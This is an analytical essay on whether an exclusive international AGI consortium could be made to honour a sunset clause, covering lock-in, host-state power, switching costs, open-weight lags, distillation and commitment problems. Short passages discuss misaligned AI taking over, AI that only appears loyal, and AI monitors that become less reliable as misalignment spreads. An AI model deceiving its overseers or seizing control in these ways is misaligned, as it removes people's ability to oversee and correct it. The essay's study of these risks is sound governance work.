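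People are still hard to replace. At the companies METR examined in early 2026, human managers seemed to make the larger decisions. Data centres also need technicians and electricity. Davidson and colleagues assume much more advanced AI that can also operate robots, so their scenario is a forecast.

Automation could even make an exclusive developer easier to end. Human staff often fight to keep their organisation open, as Dijkstra and Debre found, partly to protect their jobs. AI workers have no careers to protect, and developers could train them to treat the end date as binding. They might then stick to it more faithfully than people would. This would depend heavily on who wrote their instructions and whether anyone could change them later.

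### What has ended institutions in the past

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) take the argument about AI workers much further. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, but they do not claim that this is likely. They also examine why past governments failed to last and what AGI could do about each cause. Several of their answers depend on aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals it was given.

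| Cause of decay | Example from the paper | How AGI could remove it | Role of aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies | Needed to defend that government over time |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and copies can survive accidents | Needed if AI makes the decisions |
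| New values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | AI could preserve the original goals, and a dominant group could suppress rivals | Needed to apply those goals faithfully |
| Revolt | Soldiers or officials abandoned their rulers | AI could replace the supporters and outnumber opponents | Needed for a loyal workforce |

The historical evidence is mixed. One scholar cited in the paper considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Another analysis suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. For a consortium, changes of government in member countries might matter more than the deaths of its leaders. AGI would not stop elections, and a new government could tell its representatives to vote differently.

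The first part of preserving the original goals is storing them accurately, which does not require aligned AI. If each of three independent copies has a 1% chance of an error in some piece of data, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. Keeping the copies in different places also protects them from fires and earthquakes.

The second part is harder, because AI workers have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might alter their goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest regularly resetting the workers to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and compare their judgements. A very cautious institution could also avoid new ideas altogether, though this would make it less able to adapt.

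All of this assumes that the original system was aligned. The paper expresses confidence that information can be stored and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less certainty that AI will pursue the intended goals and keep doing so. It describes this problem as probably solvable with enough time, partly because human-level AI would be sufficient. An institution without competitors could also use slow and expensive methods to check its systems.

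The members would not regain control if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned systems would more likely rule the world themselves. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders might try to seize power with AI that only appeared loyal, and could succeed for a while before losing control of it. AI that was obviously unreliable would be less dangerous in this respect, because leaders would hesitate to depend on it.

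The argument applies only partly to a consortium. Its strongest version depends on a large majority of the world's economic and military powers creating the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. The 2026 draft treaty has nine founding members and leaves out China, and countries can create a joint AI developer without giving up their armies. However, a consortium would need to remain stable for only years or decades to defeat a sunset clause, rather than millions of years, so much weaker technology might be enough.

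*AGI and Lock-in* also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which an institution resists every source of change except those its founders approved, such as a democratic vote. States that distrust one another might jointly design AI to enforce a compromise between them. In principle, that compromise could include an end date.

### Whether a host state could still step in

The most practical reply to these worries is that governments have police, armies and control over the land where data centres stand. They can also act quickly against a private developer, as the US government did in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the public launch of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic received a US export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from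 using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It also said that other public models could do what the government had found. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to the government picking the customers. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable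 5 by 1 July.

This was an order to stop a service, which is simpler than seizing a company or transferring its models. But Anthropic's staff and assets were under American jurisdiction, which would also help with a seizure. Forethought considers a private company the developer least likely to become a world government, because its home government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over if necessary.

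The same power worried America's allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to negotiate with the government that could switch the models off. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* rejects the idea that the order was a "kill switch" for Europe, but criticises it for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat. The order shut out French and British cyberdefenders but did not address American criminals. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the shutdown set off a rush to develop national AI systems. Under a consortium's ban, countries could not respond by developing their own frontier systems.

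When the developer is a coalition of governments, a host state can still intervene, but it may not want to. The US government did not own Anthropic and had no duty to protect its profits, but under the draft treaty it would be the consortium's majority owner and biggest host. Whether the monopoly ended would depend on which governments wanted it to end.

Those who hold security powers would be in the strongest position if they all agreed and only the developer's managers resisted. They could cut off the electricity, occupy the buildings and arrest the people in charge. An AI workforce would make it harder for them to get help from inside the company, but that workforce could not do much without electricity or chips.

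If the United States alone wanted to leave the consortium, it could seize the data centres on its territory and any weights stored there. That might end the consortium but leave one country with the most advanced AI. The exclusive right would then belong to a national project, which fewer governments could restrain.

If the United States wanted to continue and the other countries did not, those countries could close the data centres on their own soil. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could also withhold equipment or components needed to make advanced chips. That would slow the consortium's growth, but the United States could continue with a copy of the weights and the chips already in American data centres, which would keep running for years.

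Legal immunity could be another obstacle. International organisations often have immunities that private companies lack. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, for instance, makes UN premises inviolable and protects UN property from search and confiscation. If the consortium received similar protection, member governments would give up the legal right to search its premises or confiscate its property, as they could with a company. A government could still break the treaty, but its partners would then have a legal reason to oppose it.

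Forethought sees an advantage in involving several governments, since the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. This is a good argument that a coalition guards against one member taking control. But having several governments offers less protection when they all profit from the monopoly and would like to keep it. Outsiders would then have to apply the pressure, and they would find a coalition harder to check than a single country.

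Military force also helps only if members can use it independently of the consortium. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, but an exclusive right would leave only one supplier of frontier systems. To keep an army that could act against the consortium, a member might have to rely on people and older AI in some of its units while other countries used the best systems.

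## Essential services with no substitute supplier

Governments might hesitate to act against the consortium even if they kept their armies and controlled the land under the data centres. If a member's hospitals, banks and tax office ran on the consortium's models, cutting the data centres' electricity would hurt that member too, as would using the shutdown switches that MacAskill wants the founding members' leaders to hold. Even ending the consortium peacefully could be expensive if users had to move to a weaker supplier.

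### What changing supplier would cost

A switching cost is what a user loses by moving from one supplier to another, including losses during the change. For a whole country, a simple formula gives a rough idea of its size:

Loss from switching = share of output that depends on the consortium × shortfall of the substitute × years of transition

Output here means everything the country produces in a year. The shortfall is the fraction of the dependent output the country would lose by using the best available substitute. The result is the loss in years of national output.

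As an invented example, suppose 30% of a country's output depends on the consortium, the substitute does half as well, and the transition takes two years. The country loses 15% of its output each year, or 0.30 of a year's output over the two years. If competition among AI developers then brings a benefit worth 2% of a year's output every year, the country needs 15 years to recover the loss. If the substitute does only 10% worse, the loss is 0.06 of a year's output and the country recovers it in three years.

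| Invented case | Share of output | Shortfall | Transition | Loss, in years of output | Years to recover at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak substitute | 30% | 50% | 2 years | 0.30 | 15 |
| Close substitute | 30% | 10% | 2 years | 0.06 | 3 |
| Weak substitute, quick transition | 30% | 50% | 6 months | 0.075 | 3.75 |
| Weak substitute, less dependent country | 5% | 50% | 2 years | 0.05 | 2.5 |

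Few elected governments would choose the option in the first row, because a 15% fall is far deeper than an ordinary recession and most of the benefit would go to their successors. The last row suggests that members would disagree, since a country that made little use of the consortium could withstand an ending that would ruin its neighbour's budget.

Ending the exclusive right becomes more costly with delay if dependence is still growing. A country with 10% of its output at stake would need five years to recover from the same two-year transition to the same weak substitute. If it waited until the share reached 30%, it would need 15 years. Members that extended the right once because ending it was too costly could therefore find it even costlier to end at the next deadline.

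The formula gives only a rough estimate. If a substitute improved steadily during the transition and caught up by the end, the loss would be halved. But essential services depend on one another, so a failure in the payment system would also stop shops that used no AI. The formula also leaves out non-economic motives. Members might accept a large loss to escape a monopoly they no longer controlled, or keep the monopoly because they feared a new race, even if ending it would cause only a small loss.

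### How far businesses already depend on AI

The share of output that depends on AI is hard to measure, partly because companies build it into services without telling their customers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report, mainly about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It gives everyday American examples of AI use, such as a pharmacy's text about a prescription or a bank's message about an unusual purchase. The committees found the Chinese models in wide use across the American economy but had trouble tracking them, because a company can download a model, adapt and rename it, and pass it on inside another product. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*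 (Smalley, 2026), these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

Smalley's article also gives the report's most quoted warning, that removing Chinese models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, however, those figures refer to earlier foreign technology. American phone companies bought cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE despite official warnings, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The foreword says that replacing products derived from an AI model "can take months of work", but that they are much harder to trace than equipment.

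Months would be much better than the two years in the example, but the consortium's customers could not begin to move until an alternative existed. An American company that gives up a Chinese model today already has several good ones to choose from.

Customers of an exclusive AGI developer might also have no model of their own to fall back on. A company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever the Chinese government decides. Forethought's draft treaty would give countries that respect the ban cheap but restricted access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the supplier's computers. Releasing the model's weights would require two thirds of the votes. When Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model at once, but they could turn to OpenAI or Google.

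Cheap access can build dependence whether or not the supplier intends it. The House Homeland Security Committee accuses China of seeking such dependence, and quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It adds that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A consortium might keep its prices low only because its founders wanted poorer countries to benefit, but those countries would still find it hard to leave.

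A good substitute would also need enough computers to serve everyone who wanted to switch. In June 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If that were still true at the deadline, a newcomer might match the consortium's best model but be able to serve only a fraction of the consortium's users.

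### How good today's substitutes are

For most work, open-weight models currently look only slightly behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best publicly available proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

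Epoch AI similarly found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if catching up required a higher estimated score than the closed model's. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems. Raschka's comparison also leaves out private models.

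An ordinary business may lose very little by using an AI model that is a few months behind the best. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can handle, and concludes that either kind will do for tasks that take under eight hours. A company that uses AI to answer customers or count stock could probably switch models without its customers noticing.

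AI services for computer security are harder to replace. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a newer model, GLM 5.3, was six to seven months behind in October. It also summarises an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who defends a network with a weaker model than the attacker's could lose far more than the gap in test scores suggests. A country might therefore have close substitutes for most of its AI services but poor ones for the few it needs most.

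The companies behind these substitutes can train large models, study their competitors' products and, within limits, buy or rent advanced chips. A ban would stop them from training large models and could restrict the other two activities.

### How the ban would widen the gap

Suppose the ban limits everyone else to the amount of training computation the consortium starts with, while the consortium's largest training run grows fourfold each year. After two years, its largest run would use 16 times as much computation as its rivals may use, and after five years, 1,024 times as much.

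Fourfold annual growth in training compute is a reasonable assumption, though estimates vary. Epoch AI's data give about 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a speculative 5×10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's longer trend, roughly fivefold a year since 2020, would produce a gap of about 3,100-fold in five years. But Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026. If nobody had secretly trained a larger model, growth since GPT-4 had averaged only about 2.6-fold a year, which would make the five-year gap about 120-fold.

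The consortium might not keep up any of these rates. Forethought estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues, and MacAskill thinks governments might find that politically difficult to fund. He also hopes the consortium would use its monopoly to slow down at dangerous moments, which would widen the gap less. But he proposes that it begin with runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it is decisively ahead from the start.

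These figures are in raw operations, the unit a legal cap would use. Researchers often use effective compute instead, which also includes improvements in algorithms. If better methods doubled what each operation achieved every year, the consortium's effective compute would grow eightfold a year and reach about 33,000 times its starting level after five years. Rivals under the cap could use better methods too, so the consortium's lead would remain 1,024-fold if they learned all of its methods, and would approach 33,000-fold only if their own methods did not improve at all.

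A shortage of chips could hold rivals back even below the cap. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

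That would roughly double the interval between Moonshot's models, but their lag behind the frontier might not double. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the lag grows by a day for each day without a successor. If each new model arrived 64 days behind, Moonshot's average lag would be about five months with releases every six months and about eight months with yearly releases. The eight-month estimate is probably too low, because a company with fewer chips might also train weaker models. Under the draft treaty, the right to buy frontier chips is a benefit of consortium membership, so companies in nonmember countries could face a similar shortage.

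### Why 1,000 times the computing is not 1,000 times the use

Training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. Three models released between July 2025 and January 2026 scored within three points of one another on Epoch AI's capability index, well within the margin of error, but their estimated training computation differed by a factor of 86.

| Model | Release | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
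|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 (speculative) | 147 |

Some developers use their computing much more efficiently than others, and Moonshot could also learn from half a year of other companies' progress. Yet even at the frontier, where developers have multiplied their training computation, scores have risen at a steady rate, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024.

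Developers with little computing power have also made progress. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the computation that went into GPT-4 almost three years earlier, but it scores 22 points higher, a gain of nearly 8 points a year without any increase in computation. If capped rivals continued at that pace and the consortium gained 14 points a year, the rivals would be about 30 points behind the consortium after five years. That is close to the gap of about 33 points between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released three years later.

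This projection is rougher than the one for computation because nobody knows whether either trend would continue under a ban. It still suggests that rivals under a cap could produce models much better than today's but far behind the consortium's.

Such a gap would put more of a country's output at risk in some kinds of work than in others. Once a model can answer a routine enquiry correctly, a better one adds little. In drug research or network defence, a model 30 points behind might fail at exactly the tasks people had come to use AI for. Businesses also build new services around what the best available model can do. After several years of monopoly, some of those services might need abilities no other supplier had ever offered, and for them the shortfall could be close to 100%.

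### Copying the leader

AI developers copy one another quickly, which is one argument that a monopoly's lead would shrink. Methods spread when researchers change jobs or talk to one another, and sometimes just because others learn that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less training computation.

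A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that this can cut the computation needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, and by much more for narrow skills. Distillation also needs surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens, while the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. Distillation could weaken a consortium's ban in the same way.

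Distillation works less well when the copy is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (model weights) at each step, scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, one with 7 billion scored 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep its broad range of abilities.

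Epoch AI doubts that copying and distillation are enough to overcome even a tenfold disadvantage in computing, which is roughly what Chinese companies face today. The consortium's lead could be much greater. If copying and distillation each reduced a 1,024-fold gap by a factor of five, rivals would still face a gap of about 40-fold, four times the disadvantage that Epoch AI doubts they can overcome.

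A consortium would also be harder to copy than today's companies. MAGIC's secrecy and its ban on similar work would keep methods from spreading, and a monopolist could withhold its best models from anyone hoping to distil them. Safeguards can also slow distillation. A source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI still found another way to make progress, releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with a new design that it says lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

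Copies may also be weakest at the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Kimi K3 still did better than the previous best open-weight model, so copying had not stopped Moonshot from improving.

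Copying would become easier after the ban ended. A newcomer could hire the consortium's former staff, train on the outputs of its public models where the terms allowed, and use as many chips as it could get. It would not have to repeat five years of growth step by step, although Epoch AI notes that even a developer that knows what to do might need about three months for the final training run.

### Ending the monopoly without closing the organisation

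The switching-cost formula applies only if users have to switch, and ending the exclusive right does not force them to. The consortium could lose its legal monopoly and continue serving the same customers with the same models without interruption. A hospital would change supplier only when it found a better one, so the forced loss would be close to zero. The loss of 0.30 in the original example applies to a more drastic case, in which the organisation closes or withdraws its services before anyone can replace them.

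Member governments therefore need to decide whether to end only the exclusive right or also close the organisation. They can lift the ban by repealing laws and ceasing to enforce the cap. Closing the organisation would also require them to decide what happens to its staff, data centres and models. Telephones kept working after AT&T's break-up because its successors took over the network. If a consortium warned voters that hospitals would lose essential services when the exclusive right expired, it would be describing the effects of closing the organisation, which members need not do.

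If the organisation closed, a public operator with its model weights, enough chips and some competent engineers could keep providing its existing services, because weights do not wear out. Users would lose only future improvements. Security is again an exception, since a model that protects a network becomes less useful as attackers get better models. A transition might therefore need a developer to keep updating the defensive systems, even if every other model stayed the same.

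This solution depends on permission as well as engineering. Because the draft treaty leaves open who gets the models if it lapses, a dispute over the successor agreement could interrupt services even if nobody wanted them to stop. The consortium's managers might also threaten to withdraw the services. A vote to release the weights might fail, since it would need a two-thirds majority, which the United States could block on its own.

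Dependence also limits what members can do if the consortium ignores the deadline. Their strongest measures, such as cutting the electricity or using the shutdown switches, would cause serious disruption in a change that should cause almost none. The threat's credibility would depend on how long a member's essential services could manage without the consortium. A country that had kept older models on its own computers could act more freely than one that reached every model through an API.

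A more lasting difficulty is that ending the monopoly without disruption might also change very little. The ban would be gone, but the consortium would still have the best models, most of the customers and perhaps most of the chips. Investors would have to finance a newcomer that might start 30 points behind an incumbent that could cut its prices. Unlike the developers of fibre-optic cable, which competed with Intelsat, the consortium's competitors could start frontier work only when the ban ended, unless members had prepared some of them earlier. Members could do this, for instance, by licensing several firms to sell services based on the consortium's models.

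Waiting might be enough if newcomers caught up in a year or two, and the speed of copying gives some reason to hope they would. Until then, members would have to keep the ban from returning. The consortium could cite the newcomers' weaker models and first accidents as evidence that lifting the ban had been a mistake, and the governments judging that claim would still depend on the consortium for their own services.

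## Whether the promise to step down stays credible

The founders would sign the treaty while the consortium was small, but they would have to enforce its deadline after the consortium had acquired customers, exclusive expertise and perhaps an obedient AI workforce. Political scientists have studied such commitment problems mainly as a cause of war.

### Why a growing power has trouble binding itself

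Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value. Some peaceful bargain should leave both better off, but no higher authority can enforce it. In Fearon's model of preventive war, one state is about to become stronger. It would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, because a believable promise would remove its neighbour's reason to attack now. But once it is stronger, it can raise its demands, and the neighbour will give in rather than fight at worse odds. The neighbour foresees this and may attack while its chances are still good.

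Fearon assumes that both states understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change, so only the shift in strength creates the temptation to break the promise. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise, so there was little point in proposing it. Fearon doubts that this alone produced the war, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one. Similarly, a consortium's directors could sincerely intend to step down, and its members could still be right to doubt that they would.

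Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the size and speed of the shift matter most. In his account, two sides share a stream of benefits. Either can use force to secure a share for good, but force destroys part of what they are fighting over. In a simple version where both sides are patient, the declining side fights now if

expected fall in its chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

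where d is the fraction that fighting would destroy.

Members of a consortium could fight by seizing data centres or closing the organisation before the deadline. If fighting would destroy 20% of the value at stake, members would act once they expected their chance of success to fall by more than 25 percentage points. For example, members with a 70% chance of forcing a closure this year would act now if they expected a 40% chance next year, but would wait if they expected a 60% chance.

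Dependence on the consortium raises d, the share of the value that fighting would destroy. If d is one half, the required fall is more than 100 points, which is impossible, so members would never act first, however quickly they were losing control. This would prevent a fight, but it would not make the consortium keep its promise. When the sides in these models avoid a fight, the stronger one takes the larger share that its new strength allows.

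A gradual shift may be even harder to resist. Powell describes another model of Fearon's, in which every concession slightly strengthens the side that receives it. That side keeps asking for a little more, and each time the other side is no worse off conceding than fighting, so they never fight. A consortium could become permanent in much the same way, through small amendments that no member thought were worth risking a crisis to block.

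States may also attack because guarding against a threat forever would cost more than removing it. Members might face this choice if they had to keep paying for independent inspectors, spare computing power and separate military systems. At a discount rate of 5%, spending $2 billion a year forever is equivalent to $40 billion today, so ending the consortium for a one-off $30 billion would be cheaper.

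Countries outside the consortium would have similar reasons to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether a country with powerful AI could credibly promise restraint, and notes that verifying such a promise is partly a matter of institutional design. A consortium would need to convince non-members as well as members that it would step down, since it would be asking both groups to give up frontier development.

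The same problem arises inside a country. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will bargain to an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asked why societies do not simply pay bad rulers to govern well or leave. His answer is that the state enforces contracts, and nobody can enforce one against the state. Nothing therefore binds a ruler who keeps power to a promise of restraint, and a ruler who gives up power cannot force citizens to keep making the payments they promised.

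Members of a consortium could face both halves of this problem. The United States, with 52% of the votes under the 2026 draft treaty, might agree to end the exclusive right in return for a guaranteed share of future AI profits. It would then have less power to collect that share, and it would know this when deciding whether to agree. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required redistributing political power. This gives some grounds for hope, although the stakes in a laboratory are far lower than those in control of AGI.

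The timing of a commitment also affects how well it works. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers bargains between people and AI systems, where the commitment must bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it. The terms of such a commitment reflect each side's bargaining power when they agree to it, so it is most likely to work if people make it while they still have leverage. A consortium's founders would have the most leverage before they granted the exclusive right.

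This conflicts with MacAskill and Hadshar's case for leaving the final arrangements until later. By then the members may know much more about what they want but have less power to insist on it. They could safely postpone many questions about how to govern AGI, but it would be much riskier to postpone deciding what happens if the later talks fail.

### A condition for keeping the promise

Whether the consortium steps down depends partly on what it would lose by staying. In the simplest case, it keeps its promise if

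p × F ≥ B

where p is the chance that members can enforce the ending, F is the penalty the consortium would suffer if they did, and B is its gain from staying. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

If F is 50 and B is 10, the promise holds as long as p is at least 0.2. Suppose p starts at 0.9 and falls by 20% a year as the consortium entrenches itself. After five years p is 0.29 and the expected penalty, pF, is 14.7, so a five-year sunset holds. A ten-year sunset fails because p has fallen to 0.10 by then and the expected penalty to 4.8. The longest sunset that holds is a little under seven years.

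| Illustrative case | Longest sunset that holds |
|---|---|
| p falls 20% a year, F = 50, B = 10 | 6.7 years |
| Penalty doubled to 100 | 9.8 years |
| Gain from staying grows 10% a year | 4.7 years |
| p falls 10% a year | 14.3 years |
| p falls 5% a year | 29.3 years |
| p falls 50% a year | 2.2 years |

Doubling the penalty extends the limit in the original case by only about three years, whereas halving the rate at which p falls more than doubles it. Members would therefore gain more from preserving their ability to enforce the deadline than from threatening a harsher punishment. The consortium might also doubt that members would carry out a threat that hurt them too.

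The members' chance of success probably wouldn't decline steadily. It might fall by 3% a year for the ten years before AGI and by 40% a year afterwards. It would then be 0.66 when AGI arrived but only 0.05 five years later, at the draft treaty's deadline. The draft's five-year period starts at about the time when members might begin to lose control fastest.

The promise to renegotiate Intelsat probably grew more credible over time. Its members expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the promise became easier to enforce as its date approached. The founders of an AGI consortium could rely on a distant deadline only if they expected the leading developer's advantage to shrink too.

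Leaders could also have more to gain from staying than money or status. Those who believed that lifting the ban would cause a catastrophe might put the value of staying at 60, which is more than the entire penalty. They would stay even if punishment were certain, so members would have to remove them. Such leaders may be sincere. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that giving up power can seem "morally reckless" to people who fear what their successors will do with it.

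Another weakness is that p depends on who does the checking. *Human-AI Mutualism* models monitors drawn from the same population of AI systems they monitor, so the chance of catching a misaligned system falls as misaligned systems become more common. If the chance is 90% when nearly all the systems are sound, it drops to 60% when a third are misaligned. If a consortium used its own AI to report on its compliance, the reports could likewise become less reliable as misalignment spread, which is when members would need them most.

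### How one extension can lead to a longer one

The condition above covers a single decision at the deadline, but members might face the same decision many times. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which each period of entrenchment makes a longer one possible. In Forethought's example, the leaders of a world government are secure for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. They never need a plan to rule forever. Temporary measures adopted against real dangers, such as the use of widespread surveillance, could also help them stay in power.

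A consortium might use its first extension to fund data centres and the next to fund its own chip factories, which would weaken the members that supply chips. MacAskill argues that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to preserve an institution indefinitely. A review that looked routine could therefore be the last at which members had a realistic choice.

The consortium may never end if its chance of ending shrinks from one review to the next. With a steady 20% chance of ending at each review, it has about an 11% chance of surviving ten reviews and a 1% chance of surviving 20, and it is certain to end eventually. If the chance instead halves each time, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, the consortium has about a 65% chance of never ending.

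| Reviews held | Chance of surviving, steady 20% | Chance of surviving, halving each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |
| No limit | 0% | 65% |

In the halving case, the consortium's chance of survival falls by 35 percentage points in total, 28 of them in the first two reviews. Members who let those reviews pass, believing there would always be another, would have given up most of their chance to end it. If the chance of ending started higher, at 50%, and then halved with each review, the consortium would have only a 29% chance of lasting forever.

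Even a certain end may be little comfort if it could take centuries. If the consortium's chance of ending is 20% at the first review, half the initial chance at the second, a third of the initial chance at the third, and so on, it is certain to end eventually. But it has a 34% chance of surviving 100 reviews, which would take 500 years at five-year intervals. Longer intervals can also delay the end. Under MacAskill's pattern of periods that double from ten years, the fourth review would take place 150 years after the founding, and a consortium with a steady 20% chance of ending at each review would have a 41% chance of surviving all four.

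There is little direct evidence that the chance of ending would halve, or fall at all. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies become less likely to close after about their fifth year. But a group's average risk can fall even if no agency entrenches itself, because the fragile ones close first. If half of a group of agencies have a 40% chance of ending at each review and the other half have a 5% chance, the average falls from 22.5% at the first review to about 15% at the third, although no agency's own chance has changed. Intelsat and AT&T, meanwhile, became easier to challenge as rival technologies improved. Whether a consortium did too would depend largely on whether comparable rival technologies could develop outside it.

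Repeated extensions can also be harmless. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines a leading country that pauses frontier AI development for a month, learns that it needs more time, and extends the pause by another month, then by several. He thinks this is a good way to reach a long pause that nobody would have accepted at the start. A consortium might be extended for equally sound reasons. Jacob Watts, a reader, replied that the story about a government entrenching itself treats its motives as fixed, but people who pause to reflect may change their minds. He added that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself gradually become a lock-in.

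The consortium might give the same reasons for an honest extension as for a self-serving one, so members could not easily use those reasons to tell the two apart. They would learn more by asking whether they could still refuse the next extension. An extension that came with new inspectors and more computing power under members' control would leave them freer to refuse, while one that only gave the consortium more time would probably weaken their position at the next review.

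### Intelsat, AT&T and the consortium compared

How quickly members would lose control depends on the pace of AI progress and the size of the consortium's lead. The table compares two possible futures with the earlier monopolies, using the four requirements for ending a monopoly. The consortium's entries are forecasts.

| Requirement | AT&T | Intelsat | Consortium: slow progress, small lead | Consortium: fast progress, large lead |
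|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that want an ending | Yes, though the Defense Department objected | Yes, once competition and the end of the Cold War changed members' interests | Mixed, with profits and habit favouring delay | Uncertain, with fear of the consortium set against fear of a new race |
| Knowledge | Good, with independent engineers and rival firms | Good, with access to technical data | Fairly good, if inspectors have access | Poor, because evidence dates quickly and most of it is inside |
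| Power to enforce | Strong, through courts and a regulator | Moderate, through votes, withdrawal and control of ground stations | Strong, if host states agree | Strong at first, then possibly weak |
| A substitute | Good, with microwave networks and successor companies | Good, with regional satellites and fibre-optic cable | Fair, with close rivals or licensed firms | Poor for the most advanced work |

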